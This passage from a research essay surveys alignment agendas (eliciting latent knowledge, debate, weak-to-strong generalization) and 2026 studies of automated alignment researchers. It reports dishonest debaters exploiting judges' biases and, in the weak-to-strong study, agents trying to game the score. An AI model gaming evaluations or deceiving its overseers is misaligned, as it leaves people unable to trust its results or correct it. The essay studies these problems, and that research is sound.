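The estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw, and the prover can't show that any single estimate is too low without knowing which steps are sound. But an honest argument of 1,000 steps would look just as doubtful, so the guarantee covers only questions that have an honest argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates.

Theorists have also begun to study the judge. Work from 2026 measures how much human judgment a debate uses. In the same year, Voudouris and colleagues showed that a dishonest debater could win if the judge makes systematic errors, and suggested that a varied jury might reduce the risk. Bowkis and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether debate can combine many pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

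### Human and AI judges in October 2026

Two studies from October 2026 test judges who must rely on the arguments alone. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements in three short turns each. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people in all.

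| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate, unlike consultancy, clearly moved people toward the truth. But their accuracy after the debate was 57.6 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages fit 92 people giving 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed, they would have got at least 53 right about 9 percent of the time. When the judges had to answer a related question after the debate, their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which could easily be chance. The results for AI judges varied by model, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be chance.

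Irving and colleagues meant a model to stand in for people as the judge during training. If debate helps people but not weaker models, the evidence from human judges supports the idea of debate but not the use of a model as the judge, which is the cheapest way to apply it.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether the style of an argument can sway a judge. The researchers had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. Both sides knew all the evidence and could not invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in a style designed to exploit a common human bias. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95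 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

Suppose an honest debater would normally win 60 percent of the time. A shift of this size would lower that to about 51 percent if only the dishonest side used such a style and raise it to about 69 percent if only the honest side did. Liu and colleagues never tested debates in which both sides used it, where the shifts might cancel out. They also kept only rewritten debates that had already changed at least one AI judge's verdict, which probably made the average shift larger than it would be for rewritten arguments in general. Even so, training debaters to win would also reward style, so lying would have to be harder than refuting a lie by a wide enough margin to outweigh the effect of style.

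### A dated ledger

The tables below list the main subproblems, the progress on each by December 2026, and how relevant a solution would be to the original problem.

| ELK subproblem | Opened | Progress | Connecting argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data or penalties that favor an honest reporter | 2021 | 197 proposals by February 2022, none safe from counterexamples | Strong: success would solve ELK |
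| Whether feedback on behavior can be enough | 2021 | June 2026: it cannot guarantee honesty | Strong, but the answer is no |
| Truth directions | 2022 | Small gains in 2022, a serious objection in 2023 | Weak: the probe may track what people believe |
| Models trained to answer falsely or keep secrets | 2023 | Good recovery of answers in 2023, more methods by 2025 | Weak: people already know the answers |
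| Detecting measurement tampering | 2023 | Better than simple methods, far from solved | Moderate: the right kind of failure, in easy cases |
| Explaining a network's behavior | 2022 | By 2026, good estimates for some random networks | Strong if every later step works |

| Debate subproblem | Opened | Progress | Connecting argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether an honest debater can afford to win | 2018 | Proved in 2023 for an idealized judge | Moderate: real judges make errors |
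| Obfuscated arguments | 2020 | A partial remedy in 2025 | Strong where honest arguments are robust |
| Judges who cannot see the evidence | 2018 | Large gains in 2023 and 2024 | Moderate: a real system may have nothing to quote |
| Judges who know less but have the same evidence | 2024 | Mixed results up to October 2026 | Strong: close to the intended use |
| Training models through debate | 2018 | Gains in 2024 and 2026, with some exploitation of judges | Strong: this is the original proposal |

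Another reader might rate some of the connecting arguments a step higher or lower. But on almost any reading, the ELK subproblems with the best results have the weakest connection to the worst case. Debate has a better record because some of its progress is on subproblems that matter directly to the original proposal.

### The verdict after one, three and five years

An evaluator who had fixed the dates in advance would have found this:

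| Age | ELK | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | December 2022: no solution, and a new approach without a central definition | May 2019: a theorem and an experiment with digits |
| Three years | December 2024: good results on easier versions, few on the worst case | May 2021: a new problem, obfuscated arguments, and no remedy |
| Five years | December 2026: a proof that one route cannot guarantee honesty, and estimates for random networks | May 2023: failed experiments with short debates |

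Debate would have looked like a failure on each of these dates. The first clear success with human judges and the theorem on doubly-efficient debate both appeared in November 2023, six months after the last date. The evaluator could have avoided this mistake by separating subproblems that people had tried and failed to solve from those that nobody could attempt yet. For most of the first five years, the obstacle was that language models argued badly, and someone who expected them to improve had good reason to keep the frame.

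The verdict on ELK depends on which subproblems an evaluator counts. One who counted only the worst-case subproblems would have reported little success after one, three or five years, while one who also counted truth directions, false answers and tampering tests would have reported steady progress from the end of 2022. Christiano and colleagues did not list those three subproblems in 2021, so a strict rule against adding subproblems later would exclude them, along with ARC's own new approach.

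### A good frame or a fashionable one

In January and February 2022, ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among alignment researchers in Berkeley, and people held weekend retreats about it. One contest entrant most valued the report's game between builder and breaker, and thought ELK had given newcomers a shared language and a concrete problem to try. The same person suspected that it had made researchers' thinking less independent, and recalled that many people didn't understand how a solution would fit into a larger plan for alignment. Another reviewer ranked the report among the most important alignment posts of 2021, partly because it focused so much attention on one problem, but stressed that the problem was old. A third praised it as a model of how to present a problem, but said they had given up after the first few pages.

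The entrant also persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK, and the friend later joined Anthropic to do safety research. This is a benefit, but any popular problem might have had the same effect.

Counting solved subproblems wouldn't separate popularity from merit. If ARC had run its contest for the imaginary project on reporting surprise, and we no longer assume that project is as hard as ELK, entrants would probably have solved most of its subproblems within months. To train a model to report which videos would surprise a viewer, developers could show people videos and ask whether they were surprised. The viewer's reaction is the right answer, so the human simulator, which is a failure in ELK, would be the reporter they wanted. On tractability alone, the useless project would have scored far higher than ELK, and its flaw would have been visible only in the connecting argument.

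A frame can also get credit for later work that it did not cause. In 2022 ARC predicted that many groups would study problems close to anomaly detection, most of them for reasons unrelated to ARC. Developers want to know when a model is lying whether or not they have read the ELK report, so some of the research on probes and hidden knowledge would have happened anyway. The debate experiments are easier to credit to the 2018 proposal, since few people would otherwise have had two models argue before a weaker judge.

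Whether a result could count against a frame is a better test of it than the number of successes. The debate studies of October 2026 could have found that human judges do no better after a debate than before it, which would have damaged debate's central claim. For most of its first five years, ELK had nothing comparable outside the game of builder and breaker, where a counterexample defeats one strategy but does not count against the frame. ARC's current work comes closer. Christiano thinks that if its bet on explaining neural networks fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

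## What automated researchers do when the problem is given and when it is not

People did most of the follow-up work on ELK and debate, so the results of each depend on both the question and the skill of the people who worked on it. AI agents can now do much of the work on an already framed problem with little help. In 2026, some researchers gave teams of agents alignment problems that people had already framed, while others built AI systems to find problems on their own.

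### A frame that came with a score

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started from the same worry as ELK and debate, that people will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test that kind of supervision directly yet. Earlier researchers had mostly used theory and toy examples or studied people supervising models weak enough to check. Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small, weak model, which changed the question to whether that model's labels can bring out everything a much larger model can do.

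They first train the small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. They then train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR), as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out, is

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

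A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached its own ceiling. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks. They raised this to nearly 80 percent by also rewarding the large model for confident answers, even where it disagreed with its supervisor. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and no method worked in every setting.

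This frame also had precursors, including sandwiching, a proposal that uses weaker and stronger humans. The frame assumes that the large model already knows how to do the task, so the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. Burns and colleagues described their setup as a general way to study problems like ELK by experiment.

They also pointed out weaknesses in the connecting argument. A future model will probably have a detailed picture of how people think, which could make it easy for the model to copy human mistakes, as the human simulator does. Today's large models, by contrast, may never have learned what mistakes small models make. They have also read a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, so human-level answers may be unusually easy to elicit from them.

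Researchers could start working in this frame immediately, using any two models and no human raters. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) presented it as a new research direction and announced a $10 million grants program for work on aligning superhuman systems. EleutherAI later tried several changes to the training method, and only one, a variant of the reward for confidence, showed possible signs of helping consistently.

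### Nine agents and one number

A computer can calculate PGR, so AI agents can work on it unattended. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of nine agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. They had to train a model to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, using labels from a model about an eighth of its size.

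Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Some of their methods built on earlier human research on ELK. One, with a PGR of 0.93, began by looking for a truth direction in the large model's internal activity. Some agents also tried to game the score, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they detected.

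The agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on fresh data. That method still reached 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on coding problems. Another method reached 0.75 on math but worsened results on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the stronger methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a gain of half a point, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that they implemented the idea too simply.

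The frame did extremely well on tractability alone, because the agents nearly closed the gap on the main dataset in less than a week. But the method the researchers transferred to a production model didn't measurably improve it, and supervising a system more capable than any human is a much larger step than that transfer. The PGR of 0.97 does little to support the connecting argument, though one failed transfer doesn't refute it.

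Besides framing the problem, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples. In a comparison run without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR. In preliminary tests, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, whether it was a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that the researchers had Claude write in advance.

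Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. But whoever designs an evaluation decides what counts as success, which is part of framing the problem. Anthropic also says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

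In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten alignment failures to mitigate, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). The researchers chose the failures and selected three to five sets of benchmark questions for each, as well as a further set that the agents never saw. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours.

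On each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance from the model's starting point to a perfect result that a method had closed. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean. If a method closed 80, 40 and 20 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, its combined score would be

(0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2)^(1/3) = 0.4.

If it made no progress on one of them, its combined score would be zero, however well it did on the others.

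The agents found methods that helped with all ten failures, and the gains carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to larger models. In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They used about 2,400 training examples to raise its score to 65 percent on an audit in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behavior. The released model scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

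For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and improve their ideas and the researchers could not. The agents' result for each failure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high by luck alone. The study may also not have included the strongest alignment researchers.

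A second experiment tested whether agents need a person to choose their direction. In 30 runs, the agents had to start from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own starting point. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although varied starting points had helped a great deal in April.

Human ideas may still be useful despite this result. All the agents began by reading a survey of published research, which four other AI agents had compiled, and they could abandon the human idea after a fair try. In a single test on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the best result from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the gap. The agents also stayed close to what they read. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed the same approach from one 2023 paper.

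The researchers pushed the agents toward less familiar ideas by rejecting any that an AI judge did not find novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating then rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the ratings for human ideas. In the audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Even with the frame fixed, a high novelty rating did not reliably indicate the better method.

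### What people still contributed

These results suggest that people may no longer be needed to supply taste within a frame, at least when a computer can score each attempt quickly. The agents beat the ideas of experienced researchers and gained nothing from a human starting point. An outcome score also matters less in this setting. If a test takes half an hour on one processor, a research group can test two competing ideas instead of asking a judge to predict which will win.

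But people had already made every framing choice: which failures to study, which benchmarks represented them, what data the agents could use, and how much damage to a model's other abilities was acceptable. These choices affected the results. All ten final methods lowered scores for following instructions, by up to 12 points, but each drop was small enough to pass the researchers' check. With a stricter check, other methods might have won.

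Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labor, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. They name ELK as an example of hard-to-supervise work their study leaves out. They also warn that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too mild in weaker models to seem worth measuring. The study's new title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), includes this limit.

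Both readings can be true, and neither Anthropic study can show how much the frame contributed, because no run changed who chose it. The studies do show that work inside some frames has become cheap. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so the April experiment's $18,000 cost would have bought 120 hours of one person's time. At such prices, trying a bad frame wastes less money, but a near-perfect score on a measure that has little to do with the original concern also becomes easier to reach. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, so agreement among many of them would be weak evidence that the measure is sound.

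### Who formulated the question

*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) proposes a scale for recording who came up with a research question. The examples in the table apply the scale to the SmartVault.

| Level | Who formulated the question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F-0 | A person gives the AI system a specific problem to solve | The system looks for a flaw in a given training strategy |
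| F-1 | A person gives a broad goal or first question, and the system changes it enough to redirect the research | Someone asks for better cameras, and the system suggests asking the predictor what it knows |
| F-2 | A person names only a general area, and the system finds a question and explains why it is new and important | Someone asks for ideas in AI safety, and the system proposes ELK |

Rewording a problem or suggesting a close variant does not raise the level. A system could reframe a problem at F-1, since somebody must have a question before the system can replace it.

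Tian and Narayanan applied the scale to 24 recent AI-assisted results in information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression). AI systems found counterexamples and proofs, and in some cases helped sharpen intermediate questions. But people formulated the main problem every time, so all 24 results were rated F-0.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If AI systems had originated or redirected the question in 12 percent of such work, a random sample of 24 would still contain no examples about 5 percent of the time. The actual sample was not random. Tian and Narayanan chose the cases as illustrations, and several concern the same conjecture. An AI result is also more likely to attract attention if it settles a question people already care about. Tian and Narayanan add that authors may not want to disclose that an AI system thought of their problem.

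### Systems that look for the problem

A few systems do start without a specific question. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a coding agent one or two sentences about where to look and let it choose the question. Another model criticized the five leading candidates, and the agent chose the one with the highest total score for qualities such as impact, novelty and generality. All five reported runs produced a finished paper. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is usually lower than the main conference's.

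These questions may qualify as F-2, but what Fujimura wrote in the instructions seems to have had a large effect on them. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the agent proposed topics such as data caches. In one of those runs, 7 of its 15 candidates were about storage, compression or similar topics, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage. Fujimura then removed the field and suggested societal problems that could be studied with open data, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about such problems. Other instructions changed too, so this was not a controlled test.

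InciteResearch, which Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, describe, comes closer to deliberate reframing. A researcher begins with a vague dissatisfaction, and the system draws out a topic and lists the assumptions behind it. It rates each assumption for feasibility (whether there is a practical way around it) and novelty (whether dropping it would open unexplored territory), and drops the one with the highest product:

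a* = arg max φ(a) × ν(a),

where φ is feasibility and ν is novelty. The system then rewrites the problem without that assumption.

Like the combined scores discussed earlier, the formula does not measure whether the new problem still serves the old concern. Suppose the SmartVault's designers assume that raters can learn about a plan only from its predicted video, and that the AI must report in a language people know. If the first assumption scores 0.5 for feasibility and 0.6 for novelty, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.9, their products are 0.30 and 0.54. The system would drop the second assumption and propose reports in an invented language, which would do nothing to protect the diamond. A later step checks whether the proposed method follows from the new problem, but that would not catch this error.

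Yu and Qiu tested InciteResearch on vague remarks in four scientific fields and had two AI models rate the resulting proposals from 1 to 5.

| System | Novelty | Feasibility | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model with a direct prompt | 3.67 | 3.44 | 3.81 |
| InciteResearch | 4.25 | 3.09 | 4.40 |
| InciteResearch without the assumption-breaking step | 3.50 | 2.72 | 3.72 |

Removing the assumption-breaking step lowered all three ratings, but it also left the system worse than a single model with a direct prompt. The later steps need its output, so the comparison may exaggerate how much breaking an assumption adds. Two professors rated 26 of the proposals, all on cancer prognosis, and agreed moderately well with the AI judges (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). All these ratings are of written proposals, and do not show whether the proposed research would succeed.

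*SGHA* describes a system that starts from published papers. It extracts what each method assumes and where it fails, then searches for patterns across papers, such as several methods failing under the same condition. From 1,250 machine learning papers, it kept 39 gaps and turned them into 15 groups of related problems.

One of these systems changed a question much as Euler did. It found that researchers had analyzed a decision-making algorithm only under simple assumptions about rewards. Its first version of the problem was how to extend the algorithm to more complicated rewards, and its final version was when the underlying approach must fail. A system like this might also have identified ELK's central difficulty if it had read blogs and forums as well as papers.

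Five AI judges gave the problem statements an average of 5.99 out of 10 for overall quality. Statements from an earlier idea-generating system averaged 4.55 when it used the same small model and 5.84 when it used a much stronger one. *SGHA* acknowledges that these ratings do not establish novelty, correctness or future impact.

None of these systems is known to have produced a reframing that other researchers adopted. All the papers date from 2026, so other researchers have had little time to adopt one. If Fujimura's agent had found an important question, the AI reviewers' ratings would not have distinguished it from a merely competent one.

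### Mathematics and alignment in 2026

Mathematics has the best evidence that AI systems can have ideas experts missed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how a general-purpose system resolved a prominent, long-standing problem with a construction that surprised specialists. A group of mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked and simplified the proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) catalogs new mathematical tools from OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-generated mathematics. One recurring pattern is to turn an estimate into an extremal problem, where the goal is to find the largest or smallest value something can take.

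That resembles what Polya called finding an auxiliary problem, and it is part of the skill of reframing. But the auxiliary problems served goals that people had set, such as Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers and the Mahler conjectures. A proof also shows at once that the auxiliary problem was worthwhile, whereas a new alignment question usually has no such check.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI use in mathematics papers, lists open problems that researchers have worked on with AI, 36 of them posed in 2026. The dates don't show whether a person or a machine thought of the problems. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) points out that earlier discovery systems aimed to construct mathematical objects, and that their developers did not evaluate how well the systems chose problems.

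*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats recognizing which questions matter as the core of research, but offers no way to measure it. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI systems on solved but unpublished problems, says that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving theorems. The mathematicians who run the test say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can find them.

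In alignment, the best-documented automated research is still the work on PGR and on the ten failures, where agents pursued scores that people had chosen. Neither study gave the agents a reason to reframe the problem, so neither shows that they were unable to. If an agent in the April experiment had realized that predicting chat preferences was a poor stand-in for supervising a more capable system, it could have posted a better question on the shared forum, but this would not have changed its PGR.
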